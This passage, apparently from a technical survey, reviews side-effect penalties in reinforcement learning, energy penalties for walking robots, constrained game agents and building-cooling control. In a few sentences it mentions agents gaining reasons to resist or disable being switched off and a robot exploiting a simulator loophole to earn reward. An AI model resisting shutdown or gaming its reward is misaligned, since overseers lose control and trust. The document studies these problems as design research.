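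They switched from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline because the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. For example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. With the inaction baseline, the vase is intact in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

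In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent collecting coins could put boxes where it couldn't move them back. In a world with two boxes, agents with no extra reward did this to both, and so did agents rewarded only for being able to return to the start. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, so the second group had already lost their extra reward by collecting one. The future-task agent moved around the boxes and caused no side effects. It also passed the sushi, vase and box tests. The researchers chose the largest weight on future tasks that still let the agent finish its current one. A designer could choose the weight this way without a hidden score.

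The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values reduced the average number of side effects in the three-box world from 3 to 1.04. With two boxes, the network left 0.53 side effects on average, while the exact method left none.

Returning to the inaction baseline also brings back the offsetting problem, in which the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the task reward should handle this case by giving the agent reward for every step on which the vase is safe, instead of once for lifting it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make other side effects worthwhile. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent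 that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that lets the agent close the door but discourages it from putting the vase back on the belt.

Randomness is another open problem. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere if the visitor is going to knock it over, but it also shouldn't break the vase if the visitor would have left it intact. The comparison world therefore has to contain the same visitor making the same moves, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange that outside a simulator.

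### Which harms look small

With a general penalty, the designer doesn't have to list vases as things to protect, but the penalty still ranks harms, and its ranking can differ greatly from the owner's. If the two-vase example is extended to many vases, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so relative reachability adds a penalty of 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and less than 1/1,000 for the tenth. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one, so an agent whose task requires breaking one has little reason to spare the others.

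Attainable utility with many random goals gives nearly the opposite ranking. Consider a room with ten vases, ignoring travel time and the robot's own position. While about a thousand arrangements are still possible, nearly every goal has at least one that suits it very well, so losing half of them hardly matters. The penalty for breaking the first vase is therefore only about 0.001λ. For the last vase it is 0.25λ, because only two arrangements remain by then. Both methods measure how many options disappear, although the owner may value all ten vases equally.

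Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback. These weights would improve the ranking, but they have the same gap as costs learned from human judges.

The penalty is also small for harms that the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues proved a bound on how much attainable utility can change between two states when the agent can get from each to the other. With the 3% discount they used in SafeLife, if each trip takes at most five steps, the change is at most 14% of the largest possible. A small penalty makes sense when the agent moves a crate and puts it back, but less sense when a robot blocks a fire exit while it works.

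These penalties may miss other harms entirely. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which is different from protecting the people it affects. A care robot could leave a patient in pain for an hour without losing any options. Turner and colleagues also note that an agent can have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

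In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals from related jobs. A factory robot that has learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets would then be penalized for anything that affects those jobs. This list is much shorter than a list of individual harms, since each goal covers everything that affects it. But it is still a list, so a harm that affects none of the three jobs carries no penalty.

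A general penalty can also shift harm, as a specific one does. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of waste. To use invented numbers, suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 4 tonnes of poison for the same output. The penalty favours the second reaction, so the penalty's cross-effect is 4 tonnes of poison. No value of λ helps, because a small penalty still favours the poison and a large one shuts the plant down. Mass is a cruder measure than reachability, but the same thing can happen with any measure that ranks two harms in the wrong order.

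The experiments so far could hardly have detected such a shift. Each gridworld level contains only one kind of side effect, even where the agent can cause it several times, so the agent has no other kind of harm to switch to. SafeLife has more than one kind, but Turner and colleagues' scores for green patterns show only that a general penalty on change can reduce one harm nobody named, not what happened to the others.

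### Useful changes and the default of doing nothing

A penalty on all change also discourages good changes. Lindner and colleagues note that if the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would give it a reason not to use it. Penalising only losses would reduce this problem, but then an agent may disable its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues recognised this trade-off but did not resolve it.

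Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a reasonable default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills anyway, so a stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it. Two years later, they argued that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, since the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. That argument works for the sushi customer but less well for the car, because an agent that is already driving is responsible for what happens when it stops driving.

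In some environments, almost any action has widespread effects. The weather is sensitive to small disturbances, so a detailed enough model would show that a robot's walk across a room alters it. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent with such a model would incur a large penalty for every movement and end up doing nothing. Lowering λ until the agent acts again may also let it do real damage, since the penalty can't distinguish damage from incidental changes. The problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two specific futures, but they knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

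Turner and colleagues suggest choosing λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Turner and colleagues were able to find a useful range in their experiments. In SafeLife, they raised λ gradually to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

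### Few recent tests

Researchers published very few direct tests of these penalties in 2025 and 2026. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives a likely reason. Existing impact measures require observing the state of the world, which limits them to fairly simple environments and makes them hard to apply to agents in open-ended ones.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) directly compared a fixed λ with an adaptive one. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, which were plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and harmed any animals in the cells it entered. One version used attainable utility preservation with λ fixed at 0.2. The other raised λ after each harmful step and lowered it after each harmless one, much as the Lagrangian update does, to keep harmful steps near a target rate.

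In a 70-step summer run, the fixed penalty led to 88 units of harm and the adjustable one to 61. In winter, the fixed penalty led to less harm, 19 units compared with 55, but the agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells, while the agent with the adjustable penalty visited 36. Over longer runs with almost equal rates of harmful steps (about 22.5% and 22.9%), the agent with the adjustable penalty earned a total reward of 70 and the one with the fixed penalty earned 62.

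This supports Lindner and colleagues' doubts about finding one good λ, at least in a world that changes with the seasons. It provides little evidence about unnamed harms, because each auxiliary reward was for avoiding harm to one of the eight species. The adjustable version also needs someone to report after each step whether the agent has hurt an animal, so λ would not adjust for any plants the agent trampled.

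## Walking robots: when a price on energy lowers other costs and when it does not

Walking robots usually learn in simulation, where they are rewarded for moving as commanded and penalized for such things as sliding feet, jerky movement and large torques (turning forces) at the joints. In 2021, a group at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley dropped most of these penalties and penalized energy use instead, and the quantities left unpenalized fell anyway. This is the strongest evidence against the prediction that penalizing one harm will push an agent towards others.

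### One price, five falling quantities

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and has 12 motors. The reward at each step was

r = −20 |vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20 v*.

In this formula, vₓ is the robot's forward speed, v* the target speed, v_y the sideways speed and ω the rate of turning. The term τ·q̇ is the mechanical power of the motors, calculated by multiplying the torque at each joint by the joint's speed and adding the results. The last term is a bonus for every step on which the robot stays up.

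Designers often also penalise torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and large actions. Fu and colleagues left all five out of the reward but recorded them during training. All five fell and correlated closely with energy use.

Around epoch 500 of 15,000, the robot had learned to stand still but not yet to walk. Standing still uses very little energy, and the robot used slightly more once it began to move. Standing still was never the best it could do under this reward. At a target of 0.375 metres per second, a motionless robot loses 7.5 points per step for missing the target and gains 7.5 for staying upright, so it earns about zero. Walking at the speed and energy use that Fu and colleagues report earns about 6.6 points per step.

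They trained a separate robot for each of three target speeds. One learned to walk, one to trot (moving diagonal pairs of legs together) and one to bounce. The table compares the energy each needed to move one metre, apparently in joules, with that of a standard controller, which plans the forces on the ground using a simplified physical model and doesn't directly minimise energy.

| Gait | Target speed (m/s) | Energy per metre, trained robot | Energy per metre, standard controller |
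|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.375 | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| Trot | 0.9 | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| Bounce | 1.5 | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The saving is 65% for walking but only 3% for bouncing. These figures show that the robot learned to move efficiently, but they don't isolate the effect of the energy price, because the two controllers differ in almost every other way too.

A better comparison is with robots trained on the same reward minus the energy term. All of them tapped the ground at high frequency, a movement that can burn out real motors, and one fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. This suggests that joint speed is a complement of energy, since rapid tapping requires fast joints. But the published curves for torque, slip and the other quantities come only from training with the energy term. An untrained robot flails about, so some of these quantities would probably fall as it learned to stay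 up, even without that term. Standing still also lowers them. To measure how the energy term affects these quantities, we would need the same curves for the robots trained without it.

The gaits also depended on the terrain. Fu and colleagues trained their robots on gently uneven ground. When they repeated the training on flat ground with the same energy penalty, all ten attempts produced unnatural, unstable gaits. Lifting a foot takes energy, so on flat ground the step that uses the least energy barely clears the floor. Uneven ground led the robot to lift its feet, which other designers had encouraged with a separate reward.

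### Stairs and stepping stones

Even Fu and colleagues didn't always rely on energy alone. They note in an appendix that on rough terrain they can add penalties, for example on ground impacts, because it can otherwise damage the robot quickly.

Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added penalties of this kind in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*. They gave a camera to the same model of robot used in the 2021 work and trained it to climb stairs and cross gaps and stepping stones. Their reward still penalised energy use, and it added a penalty for sudden changes in the force on each foot, which can jolt the motors. It also penalised dragging a foot, which can damage the foot, and bumping the thighs or calves, which would otherwise graze the edges of stairs.

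Foot drag is nearly the same quantity as foot slip, which had fallen without a penalty a year earlier. The drag penalty suggests that the energy penalty no longer controlled dragging well enough on stairs. However, Agarwal and colleagues don't report a robot trained without the drag penalty, so it may have been only a precaution.

Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the reward counts energy. A motor that brakes a moving joint does negative work, which earns reward under the 2021 formula. That is reasonable if the energy is real, but simulators only approximate what happens when a foot hits the ground. An error there can push on a leg and supply energy that a real robot would never receive. The researchers took the absolute value of the work so that the robot couldn't exploit this loophole in the energy measure to earn reward from simulator errors.

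For comparison, the researchers trained a robot that couldn't see the terrain. It got down the stairs every time, but it did so by falling onto each step and catching itself. During the real-world trials, these impacts detached its right rear hip. Nothing in the paper suggests that this robot had a different reward, so a penalty on sudden foot forces was apparently not enough to prevent hard landings when the robot couldn't see the next step. The researchers didn't train a blind robot without the energy penalty, so the accident isn't evidence that this penalty caused the hard landings.

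### One price in place of three on Solo12

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) compares a single penalty on power with the conventional penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. Solo12 is a light four-legged research robot. The power penalty covers the power it loses to heat in the motors and friction in the joints. Each trained robot ran in simulation for five seconds at a commanded forward speed of 1.5 metres per second.

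| Penalty in the reward | Power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, weight 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| Power, weight 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| Power, weight 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| Power, weight 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| Power, weight 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| Power, weight 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| Torque, joint speed and acceleration | 15.5 | 0.122 |

At a weight of 2, the robot followed its commands as accurately as the one with three penalties and used 23% less power. Aractingi and colleagues also found one weight easier to tune than three weights in different units. Slower movement doesn't explain all of the savings at higher weights. Even if the entire velocity error at a weight of 10 came from moving forward too slowly, that robot used about half as much energy per metre as the one with no power price.

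But comparing the robots on power favours the one whose reward penalises it. The results don't include torque, joint speed or acceleration, so we can't tell whether any of them rose under the power penalty. The only other quantity compared is body height, which increased by about 2 cm as the penalty's weight went from 0 to 10, and standing on straighter legs takes less power.

The reward also kept seven penalties besides the one on power, covering foot slip, how high the feet lift, body tilt, vertical movement, joint angles and two measures of jerkiness. When Aractingi and colleagues trained a robot on the velocity reward alone, it tracked speed very well but did badly on the penalties. Since they removed all the penalties at once, this doesn't show whether the power penalty alone could have kept slip low.

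Here too, a robot could learn to stand still and ignore its velocity command if every penalty was at full strength from the beginning. The researchers avoided this by starting the penalties at zero and raising them slowly during training.

### What an energy price counts

"Energy" means something different in each of these rewards, and the choice affects which other harms fall.

Fu and colleagues penalized the net work of the motors. A robot that walks steadily over level ground ends each stride with the same speed and height as it began, so all of that work goes into sliding feet, impacts with the ground and friction within the robot. Slip was a complement of energy because the motors had to supply the energy that a sliding foot wasted. The penalty on motor work therefore also penalized slip, which had no penalty of its own.

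The size of this effect depends on how slippery the floor is. When a 12 kg robot has three feet on the ground, each foot carries about 39 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.6, a foot that slides at 0.1 metres per second wastes about 2.4 watts, a large share of the roughly 11 watts the trained robot used for walking. If the coefficient is 0.05, the lowest value Fu and colleagues used in training for rough terrain, the same slide wastes only 0.2 watts. An energy price therefore discourages slipping least on very slippery ground, where a slip is most likely to cause a fall.

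Hardware wear depends partly on heat and other things that net work leaves out. A motor that holds a load without moving does no mechanical work, but it still heats up, roughly in proportion to the square of the torque. By the formula for Solo12's motors, a joint that holds 1 newton-metre wastes about 0.2 watts, and one that holds 2 newton-metres wastes about 0.8. If the reward counts only work, a robot can reduce its energy penalty by moving less while using more torque, which replaces work with heat. Solo12's energy penalty counts heat, which prevents this, but it omits the work the robot does on the ground, so the designers had good reason to keep a separate penalty on slip.

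*Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements showing that a robot's leg joints can do much less mechanical work without a similar drop in heat loss. The robot has four legs with a powered wheel on each, and it mostly drives on flat ground. While it drove, its leg joints did about a tenth as much mechanical work per second, relative to the robot's weight, as the joints of an ordinary walking robot from the same family. The squared torque in its legs, which determines heat loss, was only 16% lower, though the wheeled robot was also about 12 kg heavier. Training penalized both quantities.

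Peak loads are even harder to limit with a price on energy. Work is torque multiplied by the angle a joint turns, so a jolt of 10 newton-metres that turns a knee by a hundredth of a radian does only 0.1 joules of work, even if it breaks a gear.

The way a price counts energy can matter a lot when a robot's foot lands. In an invented example, a motor uses 0.1 joules to accelerate 0.2 kg of leg forward to 1 metre per second. Then either the motor brakes the leg over 50 milliseconds with an average force of 4 newtons, or the ground stops it in 2 milliseconds with an average force of 100 newtons. The table shows how many joules each version of the price would count for this one joint, excluding heat.

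| Work that the price counts | Motor brakes the leg | Ground stops the leg |
|---|---|---|
| Net work | 0 | 0.1 |
| Positive work only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Absolute value of work | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A penalty on net work favors gentle landings, making impact and energy complements, while a penalty on absolute work favors hard landings, making them substitutes. Switching from net to absolute work to close the simulator loophole may therefore create a new incentive for the robot to stamp its feet. How far this applied to Agarwal and colleagues' robot depends on whether they took the absolute value for each joint or for the whole body, where braking in one joint can cancel out work in another. In either case, their penalty on sudden foot forces would have discouraged stamping.

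### Have the lists become shorter?

Papers from 2026 vary a lot in how many penalties they use for things other than energy. If penalizing energy use made most of these unnecessary, we might expect newer robots to have fewer. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only three, on joint acceleration, abrupt changes in action and sliding feet. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) lists at least seven for a four-legged firefighting robot, including one for having all four feet off the ground. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) has about 15.

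In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to keep working after a motor fails. In the first stage of training, the reward has two terms for following speed commands and 15 others, including separate terms for energy, torque, joint speed and foot slip. In the 2021 experiment, torque, joint speed and foot slip all fell without terms of their own. Zhong and colleagues warn that a robot like theirs often has to hold a tilted posture to extend the arm's reach, and that this can overheat the motors or wear out the joints. A penalty on mechanical work does not count this kind of strain, because the robot is holding still.

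The type of robot seems to matter. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained seven robots and published the reward function for each. These functions include five penalties for the A1 and two similar four-legged robots, six for two larger ones, ten for the humanoid H1 and 15 for the humanoid G1. None of the penalties applies directly to energy use. Even with 15 penalties, the G1 didn't always move naturally when it earned a high reward.

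These counts are only a rough guide. The G1's 15 include separate torque penalties for its knees, ankles and hips, which another designer might have combined. Sabatini and colleagues deliberately reused existing rewards to compare two learning algorithms fairly, so their lists don't show which penalties those robots still need. But nothing in these papers suggests that an energy penalty has replaced the others.

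### Why a new penalty is weak evidence that harm moved

A new penalty in these long lists shows that designers saw or expected a problem, but not that an earlier penalty caused it. The lists alone don't establish that harm moved from one place to the next.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that fast gaits and kicks often broke the knee gears of robots trained to play football, so the researchers added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton-metres. The robots also tended to lean forward, which made them faster but often made the real robots fall over, so the researchers added a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. After both changes, the knee gears rarely broke. Both problems probably arose because speed and hard kicks help a robot win at football. The paper doesn't trace either problem to an earlier penalty.

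The cause can also be the robot's body. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) built a walking version of Disney's animated snowman, whose heavy head sits on a slim neck with room for only small motors. These motors often overheated in early experiments. The team gave the robot its motor temperatures as an input and penalised it whenever a neck motor was heating too fast given how close it was to its temperature limit. The final reward has 11 penalties, including one on the squared torque of all the joints together. That penalty is a poor substitute for one on temperature, because a single small motor can overheat while the total stays low.

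Müller and colleagues also wanted quieter footsteps, so they added a penalty on sudden changes in the vertical speed of the feet. The robot trained with this penalty was 13.5 decibels quieter than one trained without it, and it still followed the animators' movements closely. However, this comparison covers only things that the reward already counted.

Few experiments measure a quantity the reward leaves out, both with and without a penalty on something else. The best example is *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, in which Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a four-legged robot for holding its legs so that the joints would give way on impact instead of acting as if locked. They measured the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight and distance, so a robot can't improve it just by covering less ground. One version of the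 robot learned by imitating recordings of a dog, with no penalty on energy or torque. On flat ground at 1 metre per second, the impact reward lowered that version's cost of transport from 1.63 to 1.33.

In the imitating robot, a reward for absorbing impacts reduced an uncounted cost in all 12 comparisons, which covered two basic rewards, two terrains and three speeds. The drops ranged from almost nothing to about 20%. The abstract gives a maximum of 32%, which doesn't match the published table.

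This experiment priced impact and measured energy, whereas Fu and colleagues priced energy. In theory, the direction shouldn't matter for small changes. Let C₁ and C₂ be the expected totals of two costs under the best policy, and λ₁ and λ₂ their prices. Wherever the derivatives exist,

∂C₁/∂λ₂ = ∂C₂/∂λ₁,

because both sides are, apart from the sign, the same second derivative of the best achievable return. If a small price on impact lowers energy use, a small price on energy must therefore lower impact. In practice, training finds only approximately the best policy, and these prices weren't small. The reward also measured posture instead of impact itself. The force of a landing depends on how fast the foot is moving as well as on how easily the leg gives way, and the reward took no account of the foot's speed.

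*Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) tests a price on energy more cleanly. The researchers first trained a step-climbing robot without one, then continued training five copies that differed only in the weight on energy, from 0 to 8. They compared energy use at equal numbers of steps climbed, since a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. For one step, energy use fell from 740 joules with no price to 505 joules at the highest weight. The robots also became less reliable, and most of that loss appeared at low weights. The reward already counted the task, so this trade-off between energy and the task doesn't show whether wear increased.

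None of these studies compares joint loads, motor heat or landing forces in robots trained with and without an energy penalty. The 2021 reward would be a convenient starting point because simulated robots trained without its energy term already exist. Measuring peak torque, heat and slip per metre at the same speed, with and without that term, would show directly how the penalty affects each of them.

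## Game characters and building cooling: what a longer list of constraints does

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every extra attribute that the designer protects leaves the owner better off. In practice, a longer list also has a drawback. Each new constraint rules out some ways of doing the task, and during training an agent may settle on behaviour that obeys every rule and achieves nothing. This problem occurred in experiments with game characters at the video game company Ubisoft. A related problem arose in trials in real buildings, where engineers had to collect more than 80 limits from the people who run the equipment.

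### Setting the weights by hand

Roy and colleagues trained a character to reach a goal in a small arena. They began with fixed penalties for up to three unwanted behaviours. The character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

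With only the marker rule, all seven weights produced an agent that obeyed it, and many of these agents also did well at the task. With the lava rule added, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a good agent that obeyed both rules. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced a good agent that obeyed them all. The same kind of search over five penalties would take 16,807 training runs.

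This drop is only partly due to the number of rules. The second rule was also harder to follow, because lava lies in the way of the goal, while looking at a marker barely interferes with walking there. The grid of weights was also coarse, and some values between those tested might have worked. But a designer who sets weights by hand faces the same difficulty, and each new penalty can mean resetting the old ones, as in the delivery example.

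### Obeying five rules and never arriving

Roy and colleagues then replaced the fixed weights with Lagrange multipliers. Each cost was an indicator, equal to 1 at steps where the agent showed a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time spent on that behaviour, so a designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time" without training anything first. With other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what total is typical. Indicators also make it easy to require a behaviour instead of limiting it, by counting the steps without it and limiting those. Turning a penalty into a bonus is riskier, since an agent may prolong the episode to collect more of the bonus.

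The multipliers needed a change as well. To show why, the researchers gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed, and the agent didn't recover when they replaced the rule with a feasible one. They therefore made all the weights share a total of 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)),

where zₖ is zero or more and rises while the agent breaks rule k, and a₀ stands for the main reward. Whatever the λₖ leave over, λ₀, is the weight on the reward. With this change, the agent survived the impossible rule.

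The method worked when Roy and colleagues imposed any one of their five rules alone, but when they imposed all five at once, the agent learned to obey them and failed at the task entirely. Part of the explanation is that the reward and the rules share a fixed total weight. If a₀ is 0, for example, the reward's weight can be at most 1/2 with one rule and 1/6 with five. It falls to about 1% if the agent is breaking all five rules and each zₖ has reached 3. By the time the agent obeys the rules, it has settled into behavior that is hard to leave. It could satisfy all five by standing on safe ground, facing the marker and recharging when necessary, while most first attempts at walking to the goal would break at least one.

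### Making success one of the constraints

The solution was to add a sixth constraint, that the character reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. Standing still then violated a constraint, and the multiplier on the success constraint rose until the agent started moving, even if it violated other constraints for a while. After 10 million steps, the agent reached its goal and met all five original constraints.

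Success is a sparse signal, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets the same signal whether it came close or stood still. The main reward also includes a small amount for each step towards the goal, so Roy and colleagues set the main reward's weight to the larger of λ₀ and the success multiplier. They call this a bootstrap constraint, and it made learning much faster.

They also tried the method in a larger world with buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air.

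| Share of time or episodes | Small arena | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Energy too low | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no limit |

The agent met all the limits in the larger world, but needed up to 50 million steps. This result is encouraging about larger worlds but less informative about longer lists of constraints, because the list used here had one fewer rule and a lower requirement for success.

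Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, had earlier reversed the problem by training agents to minimise effort subject to a floor on task reward. For a simulated four-legged robot, this meant minimising motor power while maintaining a minimum walking speed. When trained instead with the largest fixed penalty on power, the robot stood still whatever the target speed. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the robot trained with the best fixed penalty walked at 0.63 metres per second and used 251 watts, while the one trained with the speed floor walked at 0.55 and used 143.

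With a floor on task performance, the agent also gives up any performance above the floor that requires extra effort. A simulated humanoid trained with such a floor used less force than one trained on the task reward alone, but it scored lower on the task because slowing down saves effort.

This reversal removes the agent's incentive to cause uncounted harm for a better result than required, but it can still have an incentive to cause harm to save effort. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example only has to arrive within seven minutes. The corridor is fast enough, so the robot gains nothing by running past the vases to save time. But if it is also told to use as little battery as possible, and the shortest route, past the vases, uses the least, it will take that route again.

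Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed that incentive too by setting the reward to zero and describing the task entirely through constraints. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, had to stand up from a random pose. Twelve constraints fixed the final position of each hip and knee. Others ruled out falling over, hitting the floor with the body, swinging a leg too fast and ending up tilted. The robot learned to stand in simulation and then in reality, whereas five hand-written rewards all failed. But those rewards contained only a term for the pose and a penalty for falling, so they also gave the robot less information about the task.

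A delivery robot trained like this would have no reason to prefer either the carpet or the corridor once both satisfied its constraints. Ishihara and colleagues deliberately left their robot's pose unconstrained while it was getting up, which is safe only if the list of constraints already covers the harmful ways of getting up.

### Did the unlisted behaviours get worse?

The Ubisoft experiments don't show whether constraining one behaviour made the others more common. When Roy and colleagues constrained a single behaviour, they reported the agent's return and how often it showed that behaviour, but not how often it showed the other four.

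Some of the rules seem to restrict behaviors that can substitute for each other. The lava rule applies when the character stands in lava, so jumping across doesn't count. A limit on lava alone might increase jumping, which the rule about staying on the ground would restrict. The simulator can already calculate all five rates. Recording them with no rules and then under each rule alone would show how each rule affects the other four rates, giving 20 cross-effects.

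Such a table would still cover only behaviours somebody had thought to define. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), by the study's lead author, gives the example of training an agent to play a game in an entertaining way. Nobody can measure entertainment directly, and people disagree about what it is, so designers must replace it with things they can count. Roy compares the result to tax law, where companies keep finding loopholes however complicated the rules become.

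Roy nevertheless recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task. Training takes longer because the weights have to adapt, but in Roy's experience the designer saves more time by not having to redesign the reward. Roy also argues that writing a detector and a threshold for each behaviour makes designers think harder about what they want, which reduces the risk of exploits. This argument is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

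### Recent work on long lists

Agents still tend to learn to meet a constraint before they learn to do the task well. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compares a new method with two standard ones on three simulated walking bodies, each with parts controlled by separate agents, under a speed limit. After a million steps, the standard methods met the limit only at very low reward, if at all. With ten times as much training, one standard method met it on all three bodies, with much higher reward on two, while the other met it on only one.

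Good solutions also become rarer as requirements are added. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), language models had to follow between one and six instructions in a single prompt. With four or more, the untrained baseline satisfied all of them less than 10% of the time. Much of this kind of decline occurs because the probabilities multiply. A model that meets each instruction 60% of the time, independently of the others, meets four together 13% of the time and six together 5%. If almost every attempt fails, training has almost nothing to reinforce. The paper's best method was designed to preserve some learning signal in such cases, but with five instructions it still satisfied all of them only about 20% of the time.

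Even a single rule can become harder to obey when there are more chances to break it. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), three simulated agents had to push a package towards a goal while keeping it clear of obstacles. The best method succeeded safely in 35.6% of attempts with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three.

One way to make a list of constraints easier to extend is to penalize only the worst violation. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), an agent that breaks a limit risks losing all its later reward, and the risk depends on the largest rescaled violation at that step instead of the sum. Designers can therefore add a constraint without retuning the others.

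This convenience creates a new gap. Suppose that excessive force carries a 30% risk of losing the later reward and excessive speed carries a 20% risk. If an agent is already using too much force, going too fast as well leaves the risk at 30%. Speeding therefore adds no further risk while the excessive force lasts, even though speed is on the list of constraints.

Another approach avoids writing the list out. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) deals with policies that must treat many overlapping groups fairly. Earlier algorithms had to go through the constraints one by one, but the new ones need only a procedure that can search all of them, for instance for the one the current policy violates most. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce over a million combinations, too many for a designer to enter by hand. But someone still has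 to choose the characteristics, and a group defined by one that was left out gets no protection.

### A building's purpose as a constraint

Cooling a building is another task in which success should be one of the constraints. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated plant that rewards an agent for using little power. In the easiest task, the agent chooses how many chillers to run, with no limit on temperature. The best policy is to run none, and all three of the tested algorithms learned it. In a harder task, the episode ends if the agent runs no chillers or all three, or if the water leaves its permitted temperature range. Only one of the three algorithms found the best policy for that task.

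The list of limits for a real building therefore has to describe the job as well as the harms to avoid. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. One site was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, and it was rewarded only for lowering energy use.

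In each three-month trial, the agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, although engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

### Collecting 83 limits and enforcing them

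The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The researchers collected them from earlier projects and from long discussions with Trane and the buildings' managers. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but had never had to list in advance everything that could go wrong. Some limits were also complicated. One capped a temperature using nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

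Luo and colleagues' agent uses these limits to filter its options. The researchers didn't turn the limits into penalties because they found it very hard to get the people involved to say how large the penalty for each violation should be. The agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on actions. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the next 15 minutes of energy use and of the 24 readings that have limits. The agent discards every combination that is likely to break a limit, with a larger safety margin where the networks' predictions differ more. It usually picks the remaining combination with the best energy forecast, also adjusted for differences between the predictions. It tries a promising but uncertain combination 5% of the time.

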